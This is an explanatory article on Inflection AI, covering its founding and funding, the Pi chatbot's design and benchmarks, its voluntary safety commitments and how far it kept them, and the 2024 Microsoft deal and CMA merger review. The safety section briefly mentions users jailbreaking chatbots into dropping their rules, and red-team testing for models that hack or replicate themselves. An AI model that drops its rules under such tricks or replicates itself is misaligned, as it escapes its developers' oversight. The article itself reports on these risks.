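# Inflection AI: the Pi chatbot, the 2024 Microsoft deal and what followed

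## The company, its money and the Pi chatbot, 2022 to early 2024

Inflection AI is a company in Palo Alto, California, that makes chatbots and the language models behind them. It is best known for Pi, a free chatbot released in May 2023 and meant more for friendly conversation than for work, and for a March 2024 deal in which Microsoft hired almost all of its staff and licensed its technology without buying the company.

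Inflection was founded in March 2022, according to *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), by the UK's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Its founders were Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. Suleyman, the chief executive, had co-founded the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010. He stayed on after Google bought it in 2014 and later worked on AI products and policy at Google. Simonyan, the chief scientist, had been a researcher at DeepMind. Hoffman had co-founded LinkedIn and sat on OpenAI's board. He was a partner at Greylock, the venture capital firm that incubated Inflection and that Suleyman joined in January 2022. Hoffman spent about one day a week on Inflection. The company had about 30 employees when Pi came out.

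The founders set the company up as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. In *An Inflection point*, Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan (2023) gave that purpose as using AI to make people better off and more productive without limiting their freedom. The company was also supposed to serve the common good and spread the benefits widely. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's activities materially affect, and the stated purpose, but the form does not specify how much weight each should get. In a Greylock podcast that month, Suleyman called it "a kind of experimental structure" and acknowledged that it did not solve every problem.

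The commercial aim was "a personal AI for everyone". Suleyman imagined something like a chief of staff that would keep a person's calendar, filter their news and argue with airlines over refunds. The company began with conversation and left those tasks for later.

### The money and the chips

Inflection built its own language model rather than renting one from another company. Such a model is a foundation model, a large AI model that learns from a broad mass of data and that developers can then adapt to many tasks. The first stage of training, pre-training, is the expensive one. The second, fine-tuning, trains the model further on a narrower set of examples to give it a particular behaviour. In *Inflection-1* (2023), the post that announced its first model, Inflection AI called the two stages equally important and said that it did everything in house. Both stages run on graphics processing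 units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. A GPU cluster links thousands of these chips to work on a single model.

Inflection raised $225 million in a first round in early 2022. Inflection AI (2023) later disclosed that the investors included Greylock, Microsoft, Hoffman, Bill Gates, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the investment firms Horizons Ventures and Dragoneer, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the musician Will.i.am. On 29 June 2023 the company announced another $1.3 billion, bringing the total to $1.525 billion. Microsoft, Hoffman, Gates and Schmidt led the round with one new investor, the chipmaker Nvidia. VentureBeat reported a valuation of $4 billion. In March the Financial Times had reported that Inflection was seeking up to $675 million, just over half of what the round raised.

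According to Tom's Hardware's *Startup Builds Supercomputer with 22,000 Nvidia's H100 Compute GPUs*, investors paid partly in cloud credit, meaning prepaid computing time. Some of the backers were also suppliers. Nvidia made the chips that Inflection wanted, and Microsoft, which had invested in Inflection's funding rounds, provided the cloud service it used, Azure. The CMA found that Microsoft had also given Inflection a line of credit.

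When Inflection announced the $1.3 billion, it also announced a plan to build what it called the largest AI cluster in the world, with 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Its partners were Nvidia and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in GPUs. Inflection put the cluster's combined speed at 22 exaFLOPS (22 billion billion operations a second) in 16-bit arithmetic. It estimated that the cluster would have come second on the TOP500 list of supercomputers, though that list ranks machines for scientific work and uses higher-precision arithmetic.

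Most of the cluster was not yet in place. Two days earlier, Inflection AI's *Announcing our collaboration with NVIDIA and CoreWeave on MLPerf* (2023) had given the number of chips installed as just over 3,500, about a sixth of the plan. In November the company trained its next model on 5,000 chips and was still looking forward to using all 22,000.

MLPerf is a standard industry test that times how long a system takes to complete a set training task, in this case one based on OpenAI's GPT-3. Nvidia reported that the part already running, 3,584 H100s in a cluster that Inflection had helped to develop and CoreWeave operated, finished in a record 10.9 minutes. The task covers about one billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read), a small fraction of a full GPT-3 training run, according to DailyAI's *Nvidia sets new AI training records in MLPerf benchmarks* (2023). By November,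 less than six months later, Nvidia's own machine, with 10,752 H100s, had cut the time to 3.9 minutes.

### How Pi differed from ChatGPT

Pi, short for "personal intelligence", opened to the public at the start of May 2023, five months after ChatGPT. Most start-ups were then boasting about how much their software could do, but Suleyman stressed Pi's limits. Kahn (2023) reported in *DeepMind cofounder’s new A.I. chatbot is a good listener* that Pi would not produce computer code, school essays, long lists or marketing strategies. Suleyman argued that a narrower product was likely to be safer.

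ChatGPT tended to answer a question at length, while Pi gave a short, sympathetic reply and usually asked a question back. When Kahn mentioned a looming deadline, Pi answered "Yikes! Deadlines can be so stressful", then asked for details and offered to help plan the work. Ten or twenty such exchanges were meant to bring out what a person really wanted to know. Keeping replies short also gave the chatbot fewer chances to drift into something strange or offensive.

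In *Inflection AI, Startup From Ex-DeepMind Leaders, Launches Pi*, a Forbes article, Konrad found that Pi could be "relentlessly bland". He described a test in which Pi had to advise an employee on how to resign. It asked why the person wanted to leave and whether they were sure. When pressed on how much notice to give, it recommended checking the contract. Konrad allowed that a chatbot probably should not be telling people to quit their jobs.

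Pi could draw on the last 100 turns of conversation with a logged-in user, even when that person moved from the website to the iPhone app, WhatsApp, text messages, Instagram or Facebook. ChatGPT at the time started each new chat with no memory of earlier ones. Pi could also speak. According to Maginative's *Inflection Unveils Pi, a Revolutionary Personal AI*, it launched with four voices, each with a slightly different personality. Product Hunt's *Pi, your personal AI* dates the "Call Pi" feature, which imitated a phone call, to July 2023. Inflection signed the White House's voluntary safety commitments the same month.

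Pi's manner came from fine-tuning, which Suleyman outlined in the Greylock podcast. The company prepared good and bad examples of how Pi might respond, some from people and some from other versions of the AI. The system then compared two, three or four candidate replies to the same question. After tens of thousands of these comparisons, and in some cases millions, it had a working model of the behaviour Inflection preferred. This sounds much like reinforcement learning from human feedback, by then the usual way to turn a raw language model into a chatbot. Inflection would have set Pi apart by rewarding warmth and curiosity where another company might have rewarded a thorough answer. It kept the details proprietary. It decided that Pi should keep a fairly steady tone of its own rather than mirror each user's personality.

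In its launch press release, reprinted in MarTech Series' *Inflection AI Introduces Pi, Your Personal AI*, Inflection promised an AI that "isn't just smart but also has good EQ". EQ, or "emotional quotient", is the industry's label for a chatbot's skill at reading and answering a user's feelings. The company also warned that information "could be wrong at times".

After Konrad's article came out, two Forbes reporters asked Pi who Konrad was, and it mixed up his life with that of John Carreyrou, the journalist who investigated Theranos. Pi worked only in English and would not answer specific maths questions. Its training data stopped at November 2022, so it had no information about the spring 2023 ice hockey play-offs. It also could not book, buy or schedule anything, so the "chief of staff" was still only a plan.

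### Inflection-1, Inflection-2 and Inflection-2.5

Inflection announced three foundation models in less than nine months. The scores below are the company's own, taken from its announcements or from press reports of them.

Inflection-1, the model behind Pi, came first, on 22 June 2023. Its technical memo, also titled *Inflection-1* (Inflection AI, 2023), reports that the model was trained on "thousands" of H100s. The memo gives only an upper limit for training compute, which is the number of operations Google used to train PaLM 540B, about ten times as many as GPT-3 took. Its main comparison is with GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. OpenAI had not published GPT-3.5's training compute, so Inflection guessed that the model was in the same compute class as Inflection-1.

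On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, Inflection-1 scored 72.7%, GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%, and GPT-4, OpenAI's best model, scored 86.4%. Inflection AI put human experts at 89.8% and ordinary people at 34.5%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Inflection-1 led GPT-3.5 by 85.8 to 85.5, too small a gap to mean much. Code was the one area where Inflection-1 lost to GPT-3.5, and the company explained that its products did not need advanced programming skill. Nine months later, the company estimated that Inflection-1 had used about 4% as much training compute as GPT-4 and reached about 72% of its average performance.

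The Inflection-2 model followed on 22 November 2023. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023) gives unusually specific details of the training, which used 5,000 H100s, 8-bit ("fp8") mixed-precision arithmetic and about 10²⁵ operations. The company called the model the second most capable language model in the world, after GPT-4. It beat Google's PaLM 2 Large, its closest rival in compute, on most of the standard tests. It was clearly behind GPT-4, scoring 89.0 on HellaSwag to GPT-4's 95.3, although Inflection cautioned that OpenAI had used a private set of questions. It scored just under 80% on MMLU, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Inflection's new LLM closes in on GPT-4*.

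Those training figures are enough to estimate how long the run took, which Inflection did not disclose. The missing quantity is utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a real training run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. The MLPerf result offers a guide. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for every token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so one billion tokens need about 1.05 × 10²¹ operations. In 10.9 minutes, 3,584 chips at 10¹⁵ operations a second could in theory have done 2.3 × 10²¹. That is a utilisation of about 45%. A run that lasts for weeks will suffer more interruptions than a short test, so 40% seems a fair assumption:

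10²⁵ ÷ (5,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 58 days.

At 30% utilisation the run would have taken 77 days, and at 50% it would have taken 46. The use of 8-bit arithmetic adds some doubt, because an H100 can run about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. At 40% of the 8-bit speed, the run would have taken only 29 days. One to two months is probably about right, and it fits the dates, since the cluster had only about 3,500 chips in late June and the model was finished by late November. The full cluster of 22,000 chips would have shortened a 58-day run to about 13 days.

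Inflection-2.5 arrived on 7 March 2024, and with it the company changed its pitch. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (2024) promised to add "IQ to Pi's exceptional EQ". Pi could now search the web and help with code, which it had refused to touch at launch. Inflection measured the new model against GPT-4 alone, and reported more than 94% of GPT-4's average performance for 40% of the training compute. VentureBeat listed the individual scores, three of which have counterparts in the Inflection-1 memo:

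| Test | Inflection-1 | GPT-3.5 | Inflection-2.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 72.7 | 70.0 | 85.5 | 87.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 62.9 | 57.1 | 86.3 | 92.0 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 35.4 | 48.1 | 73.8 | 79.3 |

It also scored 63 on a Hungarian maths exam, where GPT-4 scored 68. On the physics paper of the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), a US test for graduate school applicants, it reached the 85th percentile of human candidates and GPT-4 reached the 97th. The two models were close, but GPT-4 was ahead on all five of these tests. Suleyman told Axios that they were "neck and neck" (*Inflection AI's friendly chatbot tops 1 million daily users*, 2024).

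The scores for Inflection-1 and Inflection-2.5 are not fully comparable. The Decoder pointed out that Inflection-2.5 was tested on MMLU with a more elaborate prompt than Inflection-1, which tends to raise the score, and GPT-4's figure rose from 86.4 to 87.3 between the two announcements. The company also tested Inflection-1 before any fine-tuning, whereas the Inflection-2.5 results came from the version running in Pi.

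The claim about efficiency is harder to assess. Willison (2024), in *8th March 2024*, remarked drily that he had not been aware that GPT-4's training compute was public knowledge. If it was not, the 40% figure depends on Inflection's estimate of it, and Inflection gave no absolute figure for its own model that would let anyone check. Willison also noted that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Google's Gemini 1.5 and Mistral Large had all reached GPT-4's class within about a month. Matching GPT-4 therefore no longer made a company stand out.

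Newer models have long since surpassed all three. Epoch AI records later OpenAI models at 93% on MMLU and 99% on HumanEval. Before GPT-5 came out in 2025, scores on such tests were already clustered so near the top that they were no longer useful for comparing models. The tests also didn't measure what Pi was designed to do, and the CMA later found that the industry had no objective way to measure emotional intelligence (EQ).

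### Who used Pi, and what they made of it

Inflection published user numbers for the first time when it announced Inflection-2.5. Pi had one million daily and six million monthly users, who had exchanged more than four billion messages with it. Axios reported Suleyman's statement that the user base had grown by around 10% a week for two months, enough to slightly more than double it. OpenAI had reported 100 million weekly users for ChatGPT the previous November. Inflection gave no weekly figure, but Pi's weekly users could not have outnumbered its six million monthly users, so they were at most about 6% of ChatGPT's November total.

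Inflection AI was now advertising how long people spent talking to Pi. By its count, the average conversation lasted 33 minutes, one in ten ran past an hour, and about 60% of the people who talked to Pi in a given week came back the next. Promoting these figures was a little at odds with what the founders had said at launch, when Hoffman told the Greylock podcast "If a person only uses Pi for five minutes, that's great" and Suleyman wanted a business model that gave the company no reason to keep people on the platform. The long conversations do not prove that Inflection had gone back on this, because people who use a chatbot to talk through a bereavement will have long conversations whatever its makers intend.

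There is little independent evidence about those conversations. The most useful study, *It happened to be the perfect thing* (Siddals, Torous and Coxon, 2024), draws on interviews with nineteen people in eight countries about using chatbots for their mental health. Most of them used Pi. They described it and other chatbots as patient, kind and always available, and most reported some benefit, such as better relationships or help with grief. A 44-year-old American said that Pi and her therapist "would say the same things". Another participant used Pi to prepare for therapy sessions.

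Most interviewees disliked the scripted warnings that appeared when they were most upset. Most also wanted a proper memory, so Pi's 100-turn memory may have been too short for people who came back every day. A 17-year-old in Russia said that Pi had suggested cutting off a group of unkind friends, and was glad of the advice. Suleyman had told Forbes that Pi had been trained to avoid directly influencing users' choices. Nineteen interviews with people who already liked chatbots cannot show how common these experiences were or whether Pi helped people on average, but they do show that some users relied on it for serious matters.

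Pi was free to use, but in May 2023 Suleyman told Kahn that it or its successors would probably move to a paid subscription. He said it was important for users to pay, because a company that lives on subscriptions doesn't need to sell its customers' data or attention. By March 2024 Inflection had still not introduced a subscription, and it had to pay for the computing time used by every reply.

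## Safety promises and how far they were kept

Inflection built Pi for personal conversation, so its first safety decisions concerned people who were lonely, upset or falling in love with the chatbot. The company ruled out romance, and Suleyman said on the Greylock podcast that Pi would push back whenever a conversation turned romantic and that users "get friend zoned pretty quickly". He also wanted Pi to be clear that it was software and to disagree with people occasionally.

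Kahn reported that Pi would tell users it was not a therapist if they treated it as one. If someone seemed likely to harm themselves or another person, it would advise them to get professional help. In a New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald, Erin Griffith reported that Inflection had hired about 600 part-time "teachers", including therapists, to make Pi more sensitive and accurate. Pi took a side on racism and misogyny but stayed even-handed on geopolitics, "in a way that will for sure upset both sides", as Suleyman put it. The company had also studied how people "jailbroke" ChatGPT, Bing and Bard (tricked them into dropping their rules) and had built defences against the same tricks.

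Inflection published much more about its safety measures than about how well they worked. It kept a public web page that described its approach to safety and listed known faults. *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023), written for a UK summit that autumn, described a safety team that could delay a launch or scrap a feature. It also said that mental health professionals had helped check how Inflection's models handled difficult conversations, but it gave no results.

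The best outside evidence comes from after Suleyman's time. Sean White, his successor as chief executive, described in *AI Safety* a Northeastern University study of how leading AI systems responded to questions about self-harm and suicide. Pi was the only one that gave only contacts and sources of help in both test cases. White attributed this mainly to Pi treating each message as part of a longer conversation. If a user confesses to suicidal thoughts and later asks about the heights of nearby bridges, Pi should connect the two. The result is good, but it rests on only two test cases, and a chatbot can pass such a test by giving a helpline number and nothing else. Most of the Siddals interviewees disliked that kind of scripted reply.

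In December 2025, Inflection published its fullest rules for handling a crisis, the *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), under a California law on companion chatbots. Pi is supposed to acknowledge the user's distress and point to local crisis services, and it may pause the conversation to give the user a break. It also tells each new user that they are talking to an AI. Inflection describes Pi as suitable only for adults.

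### The worry about dependence

People could still come to rely too much on a chatbot that bans romance, since they can rely too much on a friend. Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Griffith that "the performance of empathy is not empathy" and that companionship is one of the few areas "where people need people". Adam Miner, a psychologist at Stanford who studies chatbots, was more worried about accountability. He answers to a licensing board, while a chatbot can permanently store what people confide in it without any such oversight.

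The founders' answer was that Pi would encourage users to talk to other people. Hoffman told Greylock that Pi's message was not "Talk to me, not to people". A user might rehearse a tricky conversation with Pi before having it with a friend. Suleyman added that many people lack easy access to any support. The founders' answer also included the business model they wanted, which would not reward long sessions.

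The disagreement is about whether time with Pi adds to time with people or replaces it. Griffith's article gives a small example of replacement. Overwhelmed with work one Monday morning, Griffith asked Pi for help and got an obvious but useful plan for the day. Griffith could have called a friend or a relative, but they were busy and had heard it all before. The person in the Siddals interviews who used Pi to prepare for therapy is an example of Pi adding to time with people. Neither case is much evidence of what most users did.

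The founders' ambitions made the worry more reasonable. In the same podcast, Suleyman imagined an "ever-present relationship" with a personal AI. Inflection AI's October 2023 policy described companions that would help people grow over years or even decades. The company acknowledged that doing this well required understanding the risks, drawing on psychology and sociology, and promised to release its own research at the start of 2024.

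### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises to the White House about their AI models. The White House hoped to get ahead of what some officials saw as a reckless first wave of releases, according to Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023). The promises were voluntary and carried no penalties. Wang, Huang and colleagues pointed out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that nobody set up a way to monitor them.

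Before releasing a model, the companies would have their own staff and outside experts attack it to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. The testers would check whether the model could help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and whether it could hack or replicate itself. They would also look for risks from its use of tools and for social harms such as bias. The companies would tell each other and governments about dangers and attempts to get round safeguards.

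On security, they promised to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it. They would limit access to staff who needed it and watch for insider threats. They would also offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who reported flaws.

The other four promises were about public trust. The companies would develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish their models' abilities, limits, suitable uses and safety test results. They would research harms to society, with attention to privacy and children. They would also support work on problems such as climate change and cancer detection, and help workers, students and citizens understand AI.

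In *The precautionary principle* (2023), posted the same day, Inflection AI called the announcement "a small but positive first step". It promised to red-team with outside experts, publish a list of its product's limitations and a "forthcoming paper" on safety, and share key findings about risks. It called for going further with a legal ban on the use of AI and chatbots in elections, and it hoped that comprehensive regulation would follow.

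The July text left a large gap because it covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, and it named GPT-4 as one of those. By Inflection's own scores, none of its models beat GPT-4, so the promises about new models, read literally, may never have applied to anything Inflection released. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the signatory's own best, which would have covered Inflection-2 and Inflection-2.5. It is unclear which wording should count for the July signatories. Inflection did not rely on the gap in its October policy, where it described its expert red-teaming as "consistent with the July voluntary commitments".

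### The UK and Seoul summits

Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK government asked leading AI companies for their safety policies in nine areas, as it explained in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Six companies published theirs on 27 October. Inflection's policy, dated 30 October, covered all nine areas. According to the policy, Inflection monitored Pi around the clock, used "tripwires" to alert its safety team to suspicious behaviour, and had lawyers and the chief executive review all training data.

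It also contained promises that outsiders could check. The technical safety paper was now the "next milestone". A bug bounty, so far a closed pilot for invited researchers, would open more widely to the public before the end of the year. Each new model would come with safety documents. Wang and colleagues searched for material Inflection had published up to the end of 2024 and found no safety evaluations, adversarial testing results or safety research by the company. They credited Inflection only for the closed pilot of the bounty. The safety paper, which Inflection had promised twice, apparently never came out.

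Two reviews of the summit policies left out Inflection's. For one, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues had a team of 15 researchers mark the first six companies against 42 practices that the UK government recommended, with two points for each practice clearly met and one for a "maybe". Anthropic scored highest, with 82%, and Meta lowest, with 48%. The other, Nate Soares's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), omitted Inflection because it was a late addition. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an indefinite halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Inflection would probably have lost marks on "responsible capability scaling", as most of the others did, because it promised to check safety at each step as its models grew but named no ability or test result that would make it stop.

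Inflection signed up to safety commitments again at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, although most of its staff had left for Microsoft by then. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists it among sixteen organisations that promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the following summit, in France in February 2025.

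Inflection does not appear to have published a safety framework for severe risks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. Ten of them were among the original sixteen signatories. The other six signatories were Inflection, IBM, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. That same month, Inflection published a *Transparency & Content Moderation Policy* (2025), which lists risk areas for Pi, including elections and child safety, and explains how the company suspends accounts. This policy covers ordinary moderation and is not a substitute for a framework for severe risks.

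Inflection perhaps had less use for such a framework after losing the people who trained its models, but they had already left when it signed. The standard set by other companies was also low. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the twelve published frameworks a median score of about 18%, and estimates that a company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would score only 54%.

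### Inflection's marks

Wang and colleagues carried out the fullest check on the White House commitments. They used phrases from the White House text to split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which they applied to 16 signatories. Two authors marked every indicator separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time. The whole team settled the rest. The researchers counted only what the companies themselves had made public by 31 December 2024.

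Inflection scored 11 points out of 30, or 36.7%. The average for all sixteen companies was 53%, and for the seven that signed in July it was 69%. Inflection came last of those seven, and the next lowest, Amazon and Meta, each scored 66.7%.

| Commitment | Inflection's points | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 0 of 3 | Too little detail on who tested what |
| Sharing risk information | 1 of 4 | Membership of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium |
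| Securing model weights | 0 of 3 | Limits on access to data and code, with no mention of weights |
| Reporting of flaws by outsiders | 1 of 2 | Closed pilot of a bug bounty |
| Marking AI content | 4 of 4 | Main models produce no sound or images |
| Publishing abilities and limits | 3 of 7 | No safety evaluations or red-teaming results |
| Research on social harms | 2 of 4 | Safety team's powers; work with the child-safety group Thorn |
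| Public benefit | 0 of 3 | No evidence |

The total is, if anything, too high. The researchers gave Inflection the four points for marking AI content by default, because they judged that the promise did not apply to its text models. Excluding that promise, the score would be 7 out of 26, or 27%.

A zero means only that the researchers found no public document good enough to earn the point. Inflection had said that outside experts tested its models and that it was looking into biosecurity risks. It scored nothing for red-teaming because it gave so few details, though the testing may well have been thorough. On model weights, it had written that security reasons kept it from disclosing all its measures. That excuse is only partly fair, because Microsoft and OpenAI published enough to earn two of the three points.

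Only one of the eight commitments, the one on abilities and limits, included a promise to publish information. Inflection's low mark on that commitment comes closest to showing that it broke a promise, if the commitments covered its models at all. It had listed Pi's faults and forbidden uses but published none of the test results that would let an outsider judge the risks.

The high marks should be read with the same caution. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for giving their safety teams real power, and Inflection's was based on its own description of what its team could do. The researchers' cut-off date came nine months after most of Inflection's staff had left, which also counted against the company. In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the seven companies that had signed in July what they had done to keep their promises. According to Wang and colleagues, only Inflection did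 not respond.

### Suleyman's case for containment

While he ran Inflection, Suleyman argued for much tougher rules than any of these. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, he warned that AI and synthetic biology would get cheaper and spread, as earlier technologies had. He argued for "containment", meaning the ability to monitor a technology, limit it and if necessary shut it down. He doubted this was possible but thought societies had to manage it anyway. His proposals included more safety research, audits, licensing, treaties, and using the few suppliers of advanced chips as a choke point to buy time. He told MIT Technology Review in September 2023 that letting an AI update its own code without oversight might need a licence, as handling anthrax does. Inflection also joined other industry leaders in calling for an international panel on AI safety, modelled on the UN's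 climate panel.

Meanwhile Inflection kept training larger models, and by its own estimates its training compute rose about tenfold between Inflection-1 and Inflection-2.5. Suleyman intended to go much further. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2023 that within 18 months the company would train models 100 times larger than the frontier models of the day. Its planned cluster could not have done this in time. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, all 22,000 chips would have needed about three and a half years to perform 100 times the 10²⁵ operations used to train Inflection-2.

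Critics of the AI companies saw a contradiction in this. MIRI's Soares wrote that developers scaled up by default and the most careful of them gave only vague conditions for stopping, which he called "a clear recipe for disaster". He was writing about the industry in general, but the description fits Inflection well. In July 2023 the company warned that within a decade an AI might outdo people at "every conceivable cognitive task". A company that believes this and then trains a bigger model every few months adds to the danger it describes.

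Inflection AI replied, in effect, in its October policy that stopping had drawbacks too. It argued that prosperity and wellbeing were faltering around the world, that AI could improve both, and that a developer could scale up in phases and check each one. Suleyman added in *The Coming Wave* that people who want to contain a technology need to be among those building it. He also thought the serious danger was some years away. At the Bletchley summit he did not rule out a pause in development, and said he thought the question would need serious attention within the next five years or so.

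The position was consistent, since someone can think that today's models are safe enough to build and that later ones may not be. But it depends on knowing when to stop, and Inflection never published a point at which it would stop training larger models. Its safety team could block a launch, but only after the model had been trained.

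## The Microsoft deal and the regulators, 2024

On 19 March 2024, twelve days after announcing Inflection-2.5, Inflection lost its chief executive, its chief scientist and almost all of its staff to Microsoft. Suleyman took charge of a new division, Microsoft AI, with Simonyan as its chief scientist. Inflection remained a separate company and kept Pi, but said it would now concentrate on selling AI to businesses.

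Hoffman and Suleyman had already met in autumn 2023 to discuss Inflection's uncertain future, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inside Startup Inflection AI’s 2024 Decision to Join Microsoft* (2025). The CMA cites a letter of intent dated 1 March 2024, so Microsoft and Inflection had apparently outlined a deal before Inflection-2.5 came out.

### Why both sides wanted a deal

In *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind's co-founder*, Bass (2024) reported Suleyman's explanation that Inflection had not found an effective business model for Pi. The company had also been talking to several investors about raising more money, less than a year after it took in $1.3 billion.

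Keeping up with the leading companies was expensive. A company has to pay for computing power and pay researchers well enough to keep them, because a model that nobody improves soon falls behind. Microsoft told the CMA that subscriptions were unlikely to cover Inflection's development costs because Pi had too few users.

A rough calculation supports Microsoft's claim. If an H100 cost $2 an hour to rent, a low price for early 2024, the planned cluster of 22,000 chips would have cost about $385 million a year. Inflection would have needed 1.6 million subscribers paying $20 a month, the price of ChatGPT's basic paid version, to cover the chips alone. That is more than a quarter of Pi's monthly users.

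Microsoft wanted Inflection's staff more than its product. Suleyman's appointment put Microsoft's consumer AI work under one leader for the first time. Thirteen months after adding AI to its search engine, Bing, the company had gained little ground on Google. It also depended heavily on OpenAI, and Bass described the hires as a step towards strengthening its own AI work. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was particularly interested in the later stage of training that had given Pi its manner, which he told Bass "may be everything".

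Microsoft did not want to buy the whole company. It told the CMA that it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and had no interest in Pi, Pi's users or another trademark. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported its account of its motives "to an extent". Some of the documents pointed to additional motives, which the CMA redacted from the published decision.

Four months earlier, Microsoft had come close to hiring most of a much larger AI company. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) recounts how OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. A large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which publicly promised a job to any who wanted one. OpenAI reinstated Altman within days.

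### The terms and the price

The deal consisted of job offers and four linked agreements. Microsoft paid for a licence to use Inflection's technology as it stood on the date of signing. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection could still use the technology and license it to others. Microsoft also paid for Inflection and its shareholders to waive any legal claims over the hiring. It enlarged its existing credit line to Inflection and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money. Finally, it agreed to lend Inflection some of the people it had just hired to provide technical help for a transition period.

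The CMA blacked out all the sums, so the known figures come from unnamed people who spoke to journalists. The Information, a technology news site, reported a total of about $650 million. *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*, a Bloomberg report reprinted in the South China Morning Post, splits this into $620 million for the licence and around $30 million for the waiver. These figures do not include the extra credit or the pay that Microsoft offered the staff.

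Investors in Inflection's $225 million round were to receive 1.5 times their money, and investors in the $1.3 billion round 1.1 times, according to a passage from The Information that Siegler quoted. The total can be worked out from those figures:

$225 million × 1.5 + $1,300 million × 1.1 = $1,767.5 million.

That is about 16% more than the investors had put in, and Microsoft's $650 million would have covered little more than a third of it. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Inflection would also use its own cash and investors would keep their shares. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff* instead counts those shares as part of the return.

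If investors received the whole sum in cash, Inflection must still have had about $1.1 billion of the $1.525 billion it had raised, and could have spent only about $400 million in two years. Siegler thought the company had probably not spent much of its latest round. But some investors had reportedly paid in cloud credit, which Inflection could not simply return as cash, so part of what they got back may not have been cash.

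Om.co (2024) quoted a LinkedIn post in which Hoffman wrote that all the investors would have "a good outcome today". Fortune (2024) pointed out that Hoffman had an interest on both sides, because he also sat on Microsoft's board. A 10% gain was better than a loss but modest for investors who had valued the company at $4 billion nine months earlier.

### Whether hiring a team can be a merger

The CMA invited comments on the deal in April 2024 and opened its formal inquiry on 16 July, according to the timetable in its *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024). It first had to establish that the deal was a "relevant merger situation", the UK legal term for a transaction it can review. This requires two "enterprises" to come under common ownership or control. The law defines an enterprise as the activities, or part of the activities, of a business, so it need not be a company.

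Microsoft argued that it had acquired "bare assets" rather than a business. It said that each employee had chosen individually to resign and accept a job, that the offers did not depend on a minimum number accepting, and that some employees had stayed at Inflection or gone elsewhere. Microsoft said it needed the licence only so that its new staff could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. Inflection still owned Pi and all its technology, and could decide what to do with them.

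The CMA applied a test from a 2015 Supreme Court case about SeaFrance, a failed cross-Channel ferry company. Under this test, a buyer has acquired an enterprise if it gets more than it could have got by buying equipment and hiring workers separately on the open market. The extra benefit must come from the assets having already worked together.

The CMA found that Inflection's team, with its know-how, met the test for an enterprise by itself. The team already had shared projects, priorities and ways of working, and could start on Microsoft's products at once. The CMA reasoned that AI technology goes out of date so quickly that the people who develop it are the core of the business. The licence strengthened the case by giving Microsoft access to what the team had built. The separate job offers did not change the CMA's view, because Microsoft had made all of them conditional on the waiver.

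The agreement on technical help is strong evidence for the CMA's view. Inflection needed its former staff to help their replacements, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Microsoft had merely recruited some individuals. Microsoft had a better argument about Pi, since the chatbot stayed with Inflection. The CMA answered that the team had continued Inflection's work on consumer AI at Microsoft. It redacted most of the evidence for this, so outsiders cannot check how closely the team's work there followed its old plans.

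### Counting ChatGPT as Microsoft's

The deal also had to be large enough for the CMA to review. Inflection's UK turnover was too low, so the CMA used the "share of supply" test. Under this test, the merging businesses must together account for at least 25% of the supply of some product or service in the UK, and the merger must increase their share. The CMA has wide freedom to choose the product and how to measure it. It used visits to 14 chatbot websites in February 2024, as estimated by the analytics firm SimilarWeb.

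The CMA published only ranges for the shares of visits, with ChatGPT at 60–70% and Copilot and Pi at 0–5% each. Copilot and Pi together had at most 10%, so the deal passed the 25% threshold only because the CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's, which brought the combined share to 60–70%. The CMA reasoned that Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI had given it "material influence" over OpenAI's policy.

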